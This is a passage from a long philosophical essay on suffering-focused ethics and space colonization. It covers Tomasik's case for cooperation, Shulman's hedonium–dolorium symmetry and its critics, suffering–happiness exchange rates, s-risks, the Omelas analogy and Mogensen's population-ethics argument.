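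A weak party has little to bargain with. If the opponents of colonization can't stop it, its supporters have no strong reason to make concessions in return for their standing aside, and nobody can bind the people who will colonize space centuries from now. Tomasik's proposal works better when concessions require little sacrifice and the other side is already somewhat inclined to make them. This may well be the case, since most people dislike suffering, and few of those who want to settle the galaxy would mind leaving out programs that suffer. But then the suffering-focused side is relying more on persuasion than on bargaining power.

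A deal between donors is easier to arrange. If one plans to spend $1,000 promoting colonization and another $1,000 opposing it, their gifts may largely cancel out. Both could do better by giving the $2,000 to a project they agree on.

Tomasik compares the wider situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the game repeatedly, the programs that did best were never the first to betray. Tomasik concludes that suffering-focused people shouldn't be the first either, though they may retaliate temporarily if the colonizers ignore their concerns. The analogy is imperfect because these two groups, unlike Axelrod's players, can't hurt each other equally. A small movement that threatens to retaliate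 may only make itself unpopular.

Tomasik worries a great deal about unpopularity, because violent or extreme members have damaged the reputations of other movements and he doesn't want "suffering reducer" to become a term of abuse. Friendly relations would also give his side a say in questions that arise even if colonization goes ahead, such as whether to spread wildlife or run painful simulations. But in 2013 he also saw a risk that if he and his friends brought four new people into effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, three might end up supporting colonization and only one opposing it.

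Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with the case for cooperation. He resisted it at first but says he came to see that Shulman was right. The case rests on consequences, so it could in principle weaken if the consequences looked different. Someone who believes that letting people die is wrong in itself doesn't need this argument, and Tomasik allows that he may hold a few such moral rules alongside his utilitarianism.

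### Why delay matters little to either side

Even if colonization would be bad, postponing it would achieve little, by the same arithmetic that Bostrom used to rank safety above speed. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can use that arithmetic too, by considering the quality of the future instead of the chance of having one.

Suppose a colonized region would contain the same amount of suffering every year for T years. Delaying its start by d years prevents d years' worth. Reducing the suffering in every year by a fraction f prevents f × T years' worth. These are equal when

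f = d / T

If T is a billion years, a century of delay prevents as much suffering as an improvement of one part in ten million, and a 1 percent improvement prevents as much as ten million years of delay. If the expansion of the universe also puts a billionth of the galaxies out of reach each year, as in the earlier illustration, a century of delay prevents as much suffering as an improvement of about two parts in ten million.

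Preventing colonization altogether would be a much larger change than improving it, but trying to improve it can do as much good or more. In one of Tomasik's examples from 2013, the same resources could either lower the probability of colonization by a millionth of a percentage point or reduce the expected suffering, if it happens, by two millionths of a percent. The two options are equal if colonization has a 50 percent chance of happening anyway, and improving it does more good if the chance is higher. The figures are invented, but the example shows that someone who favors obstruction would have to prove both that colonization is bad and that it is easier to prevent than to improve.

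Delay could matter more through its effect on the quality of the future. If people used an extra century to reduce future suffering by a tenth of a percent, the benefit would be 10,000 times that of the delay itself. But slower progress might not have this effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that a weaker economy could give people more time to think about dangerous technologies, but that growth makes societies richer, less hostile and better able to do that thinking. Tomasik puts the probability that faster technological innovation increases suffering in the far future at 50 percent, and the probability that faster economic growth does so at 47 percent.

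Peppiatt wants colonization postponed until someone has shown that the safeguards work. For anyone trying to reduce suffering, nearly all the value of the postponement would come from the safeguards rather than the delay.

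## Shulman's question: can pleasure and pain be produced equally cheaply?

Tomasik's 70 percent estimate leaves out happiness, so it can't settle the matter for a classical utilitarian. In March 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much pleasure and how much pain a civilization could produce from the same amount of energy if it tried to produce each. He guessed that the amounts would be equal. If he is right, the fact that animals seem capable of more intense pain than pleasure is poor evidence about minds that engineers design.

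### Hedonium and dolorium

Shulman raised this question in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates it to 24 March, three months after Tomasik listed his scenarios on Felicifia. Shulman imagines computers that could run a simulated animal brain on far less energy than a living brain uses. Engineers with such computers would not need to copy whole animals and could look for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, which Shulman calls hedonium, or the most pain, which he calls dolorium.

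The EA Forum's article *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the word, which Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some people say "utilitronium" instead, though that can also mean matter organized to produce other things a utilitarian might value, such as satisfied preferences.

Knutsson's 2017 reply spells out the comparison. Let H be the units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D the units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. Shulman writes that "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D". This is a starting guess that evidence could overturn. It concerns only how efficiently matter can be made to produce pleasure and pain, not how much of each the future will contain.

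Even so, it matters for Tomasik's worry about energy, because if H = D, the power that runs suffering programs could produce at least as much bliss instead.

### Why an injury hurts more than a meal pleases

Our own experience is the obvious evidence against Shulman's guess, since hardly anyone has felt a pleasure as good as being burned alive is bad. Shulman thinks evolution explains this. He says the pleasure of an orgasm may be smaller than the pain of a deadly injury because death reduces an animal's reproductive success much more than a single mating increases it.

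For example, suppose an animal can expect ten more matings, each of which adds an average of 0.2 surviving young (these numbers are invented). If it were fatally injured, it would lose all ten matings, and so 2 young. If the strength of a feeling is proportional to the number of surviving young at stake, the injury should feel ten times as bad as a mating feels good. A single meal should please the animal even less than a mating does.

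An engineer designing a mind can decide how good success feels without regard to reproduction. Shulman sees "nothing problematic about the idea of much more intense pleasures". He thinks they could be strong enough to make a life satisfying on balance even if it also contained great pains.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding examines each step of the argument. He considers whether our ancestors' possible reproductive gains might have been as large as their possible losses. A man who gained great power could father a huge number of children, so the gap between an average life and a triumphant one might exceed the gap between an average life and an early death. But Vinding doubts that this shows much, because fathering many children takes continual effort, whereas one death prevents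 all the children who would have followed. A prolific man also loses more future children by dying than an average man does. Vinding therefore grants that avoiding the worst single events probably mattered more to our ancestors than attaining the best ones.

He objects instead to the optimism that people draw from this. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it may also help whatever competes in the future. Someone who wanted the most motivated worker possible might even give it the worst pains possible. This would be a reason to expect a lot of suffering even if H = D, because how much pleasure a joule can produce doesn't determine which minds competition favors.

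### What Tomasik conceded in December 2012

In December 2012, again on Felicifia, Tomasik used his scenarios to argue against reducing extinction risk. He thought that if humans survived, Darwinian competition would most likely push human values aside, and whatever replaced them might run painful simulations and subroutines. He did not expect superintelligent machines to discover the moral truth and act on it, pointing out that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

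Shulman posted a detailed rebuttal on 8 December. Tomasik replied the same day that the rebuttal had made him think it more likely that the future would be good on balance for people who minded burning at the stake less than he did, though he still wasn't sure it would be.

He thought most of Shulman's points made no difference to someone with his own values. He wrote that he would accept one minute of burning at the stake only in exchange for thousands of years of happy life, and that the future would not contain that much more pleasure than suffering. Even if expected pleasure exceeded expected suffering, the two would probably be within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

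Two thousand years contain about a billion minutes, but Tomasik's exchange rate between suffering and happiness is much lower than a billion to one, because a minute of burning contains much more suffering than an ordinary good minute contains happiness. Elsewhere he described normal people's rate as something like a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. If normal people would require a week, or about 10,000 minutes, then a requirement of a billion minutes is 100,000 times as high. On the same basis, his rate of over a million to one, from the essay on types of negative utilitarianism, would correspond to about 19,000 years of good life for the minute.

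Using ordinary exchange rates between happiness and suffering, Tomasik estimated that the future's expected happiness is 2 to 50 times its expected suffering. His own exchange rate is far higher than 50, so his conclusion would hold even if Shulman were right about hedonium.

Tomasik is right that the expected amounts of happiness and suffering can't be very far apart, though he added that the actual amounts might well be, in either direction. Suppose the future will contain either some quantity of happiness and no suffering, or the same quantity of suffering and no happiness. If the bad future has a 1 percent chance, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is only 99 to 1. For a ratio of a million to one, the bad future would need to have only about a one-in-a-million chance, and nobody can justify that much confidence about the next few billion years.

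### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson mainly objects that H = D may not mean anything. He asks which takes more energy to produce, fear or pride. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we couldn't say which takes less energy to produce without knowing what counts as one of each.

One philosophical proposal measures pleasure and pain in just noticeable differences. An experimenter might warm a bath until the bather reports that it has become slightly more pleasant, then warm it again, and count the steps. Knutsson finds this method imprecise for people, worse for fish, and worse still for hardware that hasn't been invented. The count might seem to overstate the suffering of a machine built to have as many noticeable steps as possible, which could pass through a billion levels of discomfort without seeming to suffer as badly as a person with a kidney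 stone.

Under Benthamite's physical standard, mentioned earlier, the happiest brain that could be built from a given number of particles counts as equal to the most miserable one. A similar standard based on energy would avoid the problem by making H = D true by definition. But we would then learn nothing about pleasure and pain from the equation, and the whole dispute would be about the exchange rate instead.

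Knutsson finds a related confusion in Shulman's suggestion that we distinguish traditional from "negative-biased" utilitarians by how they would trade hedonium against dolorium. Suppose Ann gives equal amounts of pleasure and pain equal weight, but thinks dolorium produces three times as much pain per joule as hedonium produces pleasure. Bob thinks they produce equal amounts per joule, but gives pain three times the weight. Both would demand three joules' worth of hedonium to make up for one of dolorium, so we couldn't tell from the trade that Ann disagrees with Shulman about engineering and Bob disagrees with him about ethics.

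Shulman thought the symmetry seemed to hold if we looked at agents' choices and at the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved in producing pleasure and pain. Knutsson asks how either supports H = D. To compare the neurons behind a pleasure and an equal pain, we must already know which pleasure equals which pain.

Choices look more promising as a way to compare pleasure and pain, but they are still unreliable. Someone who willingly accepts a pain for the sake of a pleasure has compared the two, but existing animals make that comparison with the feelings evolution gave them, which Shulman wants us to discount. A designed mind's choices would depend on its engineer, who could make it gladly accept an hour of agony for a second of mild amusement, and its gladness would not show that the trade was fair.

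The best reply on Shulman's behalf is that his critics also need a common measure of pleasure and pain. Without one, nobody can say that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, or that one unit of suffering outweighs a million of happiness. Knutsson's objection therefore counts against Tomasik's estimates as much as against Shulman's. The only forms of the reversal it doesn't affect are those that don't add up happiness and suffering, such as the view that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering.

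Knutsson also warns against reading the post as a claim about intensity. Hedonium produces the greatest total pleasure per joule, but it might do so through a thousand faint experiences or a single one a thousand times as strong. H = D is therefore compatible with the worst possible pain being far more intense than the best possible pleasure. A classical utilitarian can ignore this because only the total counts, but someone who gives extreme suffering special weight also needs to know how intense each experience is, which Shulman's equation doesn't specify.

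Finally, H and D don't include the resources needed to make the hardware and its software. Dolorium might be easier to build than hedonium. For example, both could produce one unit per joule while running, but hedonium could take 500 joules to build and dolorium 100.

| Energy spent on running each machine | Pleasure per joule, including construction | Pain per joule, including construction |
|---|---|---|
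| 1,000 joules | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 joules | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |

The difference nearly disappears if the machines run for long enough, and engineers need to work out a design only once before copying it. Over the lifetime of a star, the resources used to build the machines probably wouldn't matter much. The difference would matter if hedonium were so hard to design that nobody ever managed it, or if someone wanted to cause a great deal of pain quickly.

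### Does pleasure mirror pain at all?

When Shulman argues "by symmetry," he assumes that pleasure and pain are opposites of the same kind. Vinding complains that Shulman never defends this assumption. Another view is that we act to relieve cravings and discomforts. On this view, a hungry person eats to stop wanting food, and nothing is better than complete contentment. Epicurus said something similar when he called the absence of pain the limit of pleasure.

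Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced unusually intense bliss through meditation and drugs, yet argues that pleasure "as a positive" does not exist. If he were right, hedonium would be no better than dreamless sleep, so H would be zero and a universe full of hedonium would be worth no more than an empty one.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected Epicurus's claim as "opposed to common sense and common experience". He thought we continually pass between pleasure and pain, and that unless every such change is abrupt, we must at least briefly be in a neutral state, which he called the "hedonistic zero". Relief from craving also doesn't explain unexpected pleasures, since someone who laughs at an overheard joke wasn't suffering from the lack of it.

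Philosophers still disagree about how pleasure and pain are related. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, observes that if they are individual sensations, it is hard to explain why they are opposites. Sensations such as the smell of coffee don't seem to have opposites. Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, answers that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare*, argues from neuroscience that they are not two ends of one scale.

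Moen's view helps Shulman, but it isn't enough to establish that H = D, because a single scale can extend further in one direction than the other. Temperature, for example, can't go below about −273°C but has no comparable upper limit.

Shulman does not need to prove that H = D, however. Suppose we have no idea whether pleasure or pain takes less energy to produce. For example, hedonium might yield 10 units per joule and dolorium 1, or the reverse, with equal probability. Both then have an expected yield of 5.5 units per joule. As long as our uncertainty is balanced in this way, we should expect equal amounts of energy to produce equal amounts of pleasure and pain, just as if we knew that H = D.

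Vinding's best answer is that the uncertainty leans one way, because philosophers' views of pleasure range roughly from symmetry with pain to strong asymmetry on the negative side. If we give the Epicurean view a 20 percent chance and assume H = D otherwise, the expected yield of hedonium falls to 0.8 of dolorium's. This disadvantage is equivalent to raising the exchange rate from 1 to 1.25, which is far too little to turn an ordinary utilitarian into a pessimist.

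Vinding does not think pleasure and pain would be equally important even if they were exactly equal in intensity. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who says he still can't see how happiness could compete with suffering when he compares experiences of similar strength, or even when the happy experience is clearly stronger. Vinding also asks whom Shulman's combination of great pleasures and great pains would be "satisfying" for. A person may approve of the bargain in the later, happier moments of life, but during the worst moments would say that nothing could make up for this.

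### Exchange rates and ordinary choices

Very high exchange rates conflict with how most people seem to live. In online discussions of Tomasik's numbers, defenders of ordinary rates gave examples of people deciding for others as well as themselves. Owners don't usually put down a pet with a painful but treatable injury. Few people would prevent births to avoid the pain of childbirth, and parents knowingly have children whose lives will contain some pain.

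The Foundational Research Institute, the former name of the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked readers to imagine a week of torture in return for 40 years of happiness. One critic said he would accept, and that he might accept months or even years of torture for the same reward. Converted into minutes, the various bargains look like this:

| Bargain | Good minutes per minute of suffering |
|---|---|
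| The critic's own limit, about five months to four years of torture for 40 happy years | 10 to 100 |
| A week of torture for 40 happy years | About 2,100 |
| Tomasik's picture of ordinary rates, three days to three weeks for a minute of torture | 4,300 to 30,000 |
| Refusing a minute of torture for 40 happy years | Over 21 million |
| Tomasik's own rate, taking "thousands of years" as 2,000 | About 1 billion |

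The tortures may differ in severity, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The critic also pointed out that some people who endured years of captivity and abuse have described their lives as a blessing. He took this to imply an exchange rate of about three good years to one terrible year. He suggested that depression may make it hard for some advocates of extreme rates to appreciate how good a typical person's happiness is.

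None of this shows what suffering is worth to someone in the middle of it, because memoirs of torture are written afterwards, by people who recovered. Vinding adds that we may be biased in favor of going on living. He quotes Metzinger, who thinks we "will simply do almost anything to prolong our own existence" because we evolved that way. Vinding also notes that most of us have experienced neither the worst possible suffering nor the best possible pleasure, and that it isn't clear which we have come closer to. He therefore doubts that humility about the extremes should push us toward treating them as equal. If we give some weight to Epicurean views, he argues, we should expect to be further from the worst suffering than from the best pleasure.

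The childbirth and pet examples are harder to dismiss as products of a will to live, because the person choosing is not the one whose survival is at stake. But they involve pains much milder than burning. So ordinary choices are good evidence that most people don't share Tomasik's rate, and weaker evidence that the rate is mistaken. He has acknowledged that he has no reason to favor his own rate over other people's, even though he calls theirs "insane".

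### Where the sign turns

Suppose a civilization has R units of resources. It makes hedonium from a share p of them and dolorium from a share q, and everything else it does involves no feeling. If H = D, and each unit of resources yields one unit of pleasure or pain,

value = R × (p − k·q)

This is zero when k = p/q, whatever the size of R.

Suppose a civilization uses 10 percent of its resources for hedonium and 0.01 percent for dolorium. At an exchange rate of 100, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the civilization's existence is good. At an exchange rate of a million, the bracket is 0.1 − 100 = −99.9, so its existence is very bad.

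| Hedonium share | Dolorium share | Break-even rate | At k = 1 | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | Neutral | Bad | Bad |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | Good | Good | Bad |
| 50% | 0.00001% | 5,000,000 | Good | Good | Good |

If the same resources do not produce equal amounts of pleasure and pain, the break-even rate becomes (p × H)/(q × D). If dolorium is twice as efficient as hedonium, every figure in the third column halves, but the differences between the rows are much larger. How much of each substance people choose to make therefore matters far more than a modest error in Shulman's guess about efficiency.

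### Who would make either?

The case for expecting p to exceed q is that more people want to create happiness than misery. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, from the EA Forum, argues that optimizers, agents that push the world as far as they can toward some goal, are more likely to pursue good things than bad ones, so the most extreme futures are more likely to be very good. This is plausible, but it supports only a ratio of p to q above 1. If a thousand times as many people want hedonium as want dolorium, and the members of both groups are equally rich, someone with an exchange rate of a million should still expect the result to be terrible.

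Besides, hardly anyone wants hedonium. Tomasik remarked in the Felicifia discussion *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk* that people don't widely see utilitronium as good, unlike holding doors or buying someone a coffee. Most would rather fill the galaxy with people who have friends, projects and gardens. Those lives might be wonderful, but they would produce less pleasure per joule.

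Shulman also argued that competition between civilizations need not crowd out pleasure or pain. In September 2012 he imagined two neighboring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. The Locusts would gain almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians could send out almost equally fast probes and postpone happiness until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could. The extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Because space is expanding, the race can't go on long enough for such a small disadvantage to decide it.

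A skeptical commenter asked who would bother to include those instructions, since the senders would gain nothing from the happiness. The commenter added that the senders' private utopias might contain simulated wildlife or victims for sadists, and that every probe that ran out of power might experience something like starvation. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, and that entertainers could enjoy acting out pain they didn't feel. He also suggested that people who felt guilty about unpleasant simulations might create a little hedonium to make up for them, much as people buy carbon offsets. The commenter conceded that the original objection was probably too pessimistic.

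The size of the offset depends heavily on the exchange rate between pain and pleasure. Suppose ordinary computing produces one millionth as much pain per unit of resources as dolorium would, and no pleasure. If pain and pleasure had equal weight, a civilization could offset this pain by turning one millionth of its resources into hedonium, which a few donors could fund. If pain counted a thousand times as much as pleasure, the civilization would need to convert a tenth of a percent of its resources. If pain counted a million times as much, it would need to convert half.

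Ordinary computing might produce pleasure as well as pain, and the balance between them needn't depend on anyone's wishes. Suppose strong feelings take more energy than weak ones, and a program sorts 100, 103 or 104 parcels correctly in an hour, each equally often. If it feels one unit of pleasure per parcel, it feels 307 units over three typical hours. If it feels only the difference from its usual 103, it feels four units, three of them painful, and it learns just as well because the differences between outcomes are the same. If the results were instead 100, 101 and 104, measured from 101, three of the four units would be pleasant.

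So an engineer who wanted to save energy might give programs both pleasure and pain, and jobs where things occasionally go badly wrong would tend to be painful. Pearce's gradients of bliss would then work but use more energy. Tomasik says in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* that he remains very confused about why animals have both. Even if gradients of bliss are possible, he doubts that our robot descendants would care enough to use them.

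Dolorium could also come from mistakes. Only a minus sign separates a program that maximizes pleasure from one that maximizes pain. If one hedonium project in a thousand got the sign wrong and nobody stopped it, the ratio p/q would be 999. An exchange rate of a thousand would then make the projects bad overall.

Conflict is the clearest reason for anyone to make dolorium on purpose. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats threats as an obstacle to groups with different values reaching a very good future through trade. As Hedonic Treader noted, an extortionist wants the victim to suffer, and dolorium gives the most suffering for the least energy. If a rival has an exchange rate of k and devotes a share p of all resources to hedonium, dolorium made from a share p/k would cancel all the good the rival expects to do. With p at 10 percent, an extortionist would have to threaten to use 10 percent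 of all resources against a classical utilitarian, but only a ten-millionth against someone with an exchange rate of a million.

An extortionist whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out, so the dolorium comes from threats that fail. q therefore depends on how often people make such threats, how often their targets refuse to give in, and whether the extortionists then follow through out of spite or to protect their reputation.

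## The Omelas comparison: can happy billions outweigh the tortured few?

Someone can expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering and still think nobody should create that future. Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013) bases an argument of this kind on a short story.

Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a beautiful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The child sits alone in a locked room, half-starved and covered in sores. Everyone eventually learns about the child and knows that a rescue would end the city's good fortune within the hour. Most people come to accept this, but a few walk out of the city and never return.

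Tomasik thinks that people who work to secure humanity's expansion into space are working to secure Omelas. They hope for a paradise, but the computing power that could run one could also create astronomical suffering, and he doesn't believe we can ever make that risk small enough. He adds that the comparison is too favorable to colonization, because Omelas has only one victim, while he expects a far higher proportion of suffering in space and sees a real chance that it would exceed the happiness. So even readers who would accept Omelas should have doubts about colonization.

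When he read the story in 2006, he accepted Omelas, deciding that dwelling on the child meant ignoring the scale of everyone else's joy. By 2013 he thought happiness had no value of its own. In 2022 he again gave it a tiny value, but still held that no amount of it could outweigh extreme suffering.

### Some victims are enough

Tomasik's other arguments depend on predicting that colonization would add more suffering than it prevents, or that the future would be bad on balance. The only prediction this one requires is that the future will be large and include some extreme suffering. If Bostrom's 10²³ biological humans filled the supercluster and one in a trillion lived in torment, there would be 10¹¹ victims, more than ten times the present population of Earth. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its ethical premise, that the other lives cannot make up for the victims' suffering.

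An optimist might object that the child's suffering is certain, whereas a future civilization could eliminate suffering altogether. Tomasik replies that the people of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without it, just as we can't colonize space without the risk of suffering.

That answers a point about motives, but risking victims still differs from making one certain. A city may build a bridge knowing that accidents could kill some of the workers, but it may not sacrifice a worker to get the bridge built. How much this difference matters depends on whether lives go wrong independently of one another. If every life has its own small chance of going terribly wrong, a population of 10²³ is practically certain to include victims, but if a single authority could prevent torture everywhere, there might be none.

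### Ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine such a future, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to 10³⁵ happy ones. They call this a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. By "significant" they mean large compared with the future suffering that we expect and could influence. The event isn't an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because civilization survives and achieves almost all of its potential.

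Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term in his earlier essay on astronomical suffering. Their own essay helped establish it, and by 2020 Magnus Vinding was using "s-risks" in a chapter title.

Suppose each happy being has one unit of happiness and each unhappy being has one unit of suffering. If one unit of suffering cancels out k units of happiness, the whole future is worth 10³⁵ − k × 10²⁵, which is positive for any k below ten billion. If extinction leaves an empty universe with a value of zero, it would be worth accepting an extra extinction risk of up to k × 10²⁵ / 10³⁵ to prevent the unhappy lives.

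| View | Value of the future with both groups | Extra extinction risk worth accepting to prevent the unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism, k = 1 | Almost 10³⁵ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Negative-leaning, k = 1,000,000 | 9.999 × 10³⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Negative-leaning, k = 1 billion | 9 × 10³⁴ | 1 in 10 |
| No amount of happiness outweighs this suffering | Worse than an empty universe | Any, if the extinction is painless |

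A classical utilitarian would regret the 10²⁵ miserable lives but consider them negligible compared with the happy ones. Someone with an exchange rate of a million, which already seems extreme to most people, would also welcome this future. The rate would have to exceed ten billion for the future to be worse than nothing, unless the unhappy beings suffered much more intensely than the others enjoyed themselves. So Omelas does little to support a high exchange rate, though it does support refusing to trade suffering for happiness at all.

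Althaus and Gloor's example assumes far more happiness relative to suffering than they expect. They report that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider that ratio far too high, and the ratio in their example is ten thousand times higher. They do expect more happiness than suffering, perhaps a good deal more, if equally extreme feelings are given equal weight.

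Another way to reject this future doesn't depend on how bad suffering can get. Many philosophers accept the Asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create miserable people but no strong reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson wrote that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On the simplest version of this view, the 10³⁵ happy lives don't count in the future's favor, while the 10²⁵ unhappy ones count against it, even if their suffering is fairly ordinary.

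William MacAskill finds the Asymmetry arbitrary because he thinks any good argument that creating a miserable life is bad should also show that creating a flourishing life is good. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* offers a counterexample. Suffering is a problem for the person who has it, but missing pleasure is a problem for nobody if the person who would have enjoyed it never exists. This argument supports one half of the Asymmetry without undermining the other. Someone who thinks happiness improves the world even when nobody would have missed it will not accept the argument.

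### The astronomical atrocity problem

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks whether extremely happy lives for 10³² people could justify lives of extreme suffering for 10²⁴ others. In this example 99.999999 percent of the population is happy, but the victims outnumber everyone alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one. Vinding calls this the "astronomical atrocity problem" and also the "problem of evil 2.0". Theologians have long asked why a benevolent God would allow so much suffering on Earth, and he thinks would-be colonizers should have to explain why they would allow so much more of it.

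Tomasik draws a similar comparison with process theology, in which a God of limited power nudges the world toward more intense experiences, both good and bad. One of its defenders argued that the good justified the evil. The theologian John Hick answered that God might find human history good on balance, but the victims of Auschwitz could hardly be expected to agree.

Large numbers alone don't show that the suffering can't be outweighed. Vinding's example has a hundred million happy people for every victim, and someone who would accept that ratio in a town may ask why it becomes unacceptable in a galaxy. One possible reason, according to Vinding, is that extra happiness adds less and less value as the happy population grows, while the suffering of each additional victim remains just as bad.

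For example, suppose that n happy lives are worth n^0.7, so that ten times as many are worth about five times as much. Ten billion happy people are then worth 10⁷, which easily outweighs one victim. With 10³⁵ happy beings and the same proportion of victims, the happy lives are worth about 3 × 10²⁴, less than the badness of 10²⁵ victims. A civilization could therefore be good at the size of a planet but terrible at the size of a supercluster, even if individual lives were no better or worse.

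This view makes scale matter, but it also makes the value of a new life depend on how many happy people exist elsewhere. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to such views on the grounds that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". He found it more plausible that happiness has diminishing value than that suffering has diminishing badness, but he rejected both ideas.

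Vinding also mentions the view that happiness can make up for suffering only until the suffering reaches a certain total, such as intense lifelong suffering for 10²⁰ beings. Nobody on Earth could cause that much suffering, so this limit, unlike a simple refusal to trade suffering for happiness, would matter only if we went into space.

### Mogensen's proof

Mogensen gives the refusal to trade its best theoretical support, because he derives it from claims about much less dramatic cases. As the opening section explained, he starts from the premises that ten billion lives of agony are worse than any number of lives just short of being worth living, and that enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones. He adds three structural principles:

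- Any two populations can be ranked, or are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better.

Surprisingly, the argument extends from ten billion tortured lives to just one. Suppose that a single tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. By the principle about adding people, two tortured lives would be no worse than one tortured life plus a million slightly bad ones, which would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

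The argument from the opening section then works with one tortured life instead of ten billion, because that one life outweighs any number of wonderful ones.

The structural principles are hard to reject. If some populations can't be ranked, the conclusion still holds for ten billion tortured lives, which is a tiny number in a colonized universe. Giving up the principle about adding people faces Parfit's objection that research in Egyptology shouldn't bear on whether to have children. Refusing to say whether the ten billion agonized lives or the slightly bad ones are worse doesn't help much either, because Mogensen shows that the end of all sentient life would then not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however good the other lives were.

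A more promising response is to deny that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh wonderful ones. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, the first for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and the second for trivial ones. The theory ranks populations by their total first score and uses the second only to break ties. If a wonderful life scores (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1), a wonderful life plus a trillion slightly bad ones scores (1, −1,000,000,000,000). This is better than an empty world, which scores (0, 0), because its first score is higher.

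The theory can also allow happiness to outweigh torture. Suppose a tortured life scores −1,000 on deep matters. The first scores in Althaus and Gloor's future then add up to 10³⁵ − 10²⁸, which is still hugely positive. An optimist who accepts this must also accept that no number of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing could outweigh one sufficiently good life. Many people will find that hard to believe, but it may be easier than believing that one tortured life can cancel the value of 10³⁵ good ones.

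### Is Omelas about fairness?

Omelas provides much weaker support than Mogensen's proof, because people can object to the city for reasons unrelated to whether happiness outweighs suffering, such as unfairness. Tomasik grants that some readers object to one child suffering for everyone else, and that these readers would not mind if each citizen suffered a little for their own greater joy. He does not regard equality as important, so his own objection is different.

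Ord proposes a test for people unsure which of these concerns moves them. They can ask whether they would rather spare a very happy, fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If they would rather help the wretched person, or even find the choice difficult, their concern may be for the worst off rather than for suffering as such.

Ord thinks that our horror at a utopia built on the forced suffering of innocent people also has another source, because the utopia would still seem wrong if it contained less suffering than the society it replaced. A view concerned only with minimizing suffering can't explain that. He suspects that we object to the close connection between the victims' suffering and the others' joy. He also distinguishes outweighing an atrocity from justifying it. A world might be good on balance even though nobody could have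 been justified in committing the crimes it contains.

Mogensen agrees that Omelas is poor evidence for refusing to trade suffering for happiness. The people who leave don't help the child, so their departure makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, but that the citizens could end that misery only by destroying their city. He no longer has the intuition that they must destroy it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, considering a similar case from William James, says that his own intuition doesn't change when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness.

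Colonization partly resembles both versions. Suffering subroutines would resemble the child in the original story, because the civilization would benefit from their pain. The victims of accidents, sadists or spreading wildlife would be closer to the child in the distant country, since nobody else's happiness would depend on their suffering. Someone who objects to Omelas only because the citizens use the child therefore has a reason to oppose the subroutines, but not necessarily to oppose colonization.

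Another possible explanation is that people dislike causing harm more than allowing it. In 2011, South Korea buried 1.4 million pigs alive. Tomasik asks whether we should spend our resources on preventing such things or on creating happy lives to "compensate" for them. He then asks whether we would bury the pigs ourselves to get the happy lives. He notes that the outcomes are the same. So if the second question troubles us more, the outcomes can't explain the extra reluctance, and that reluctance isn't evidence about whether the happy lives outweigh the suffering.

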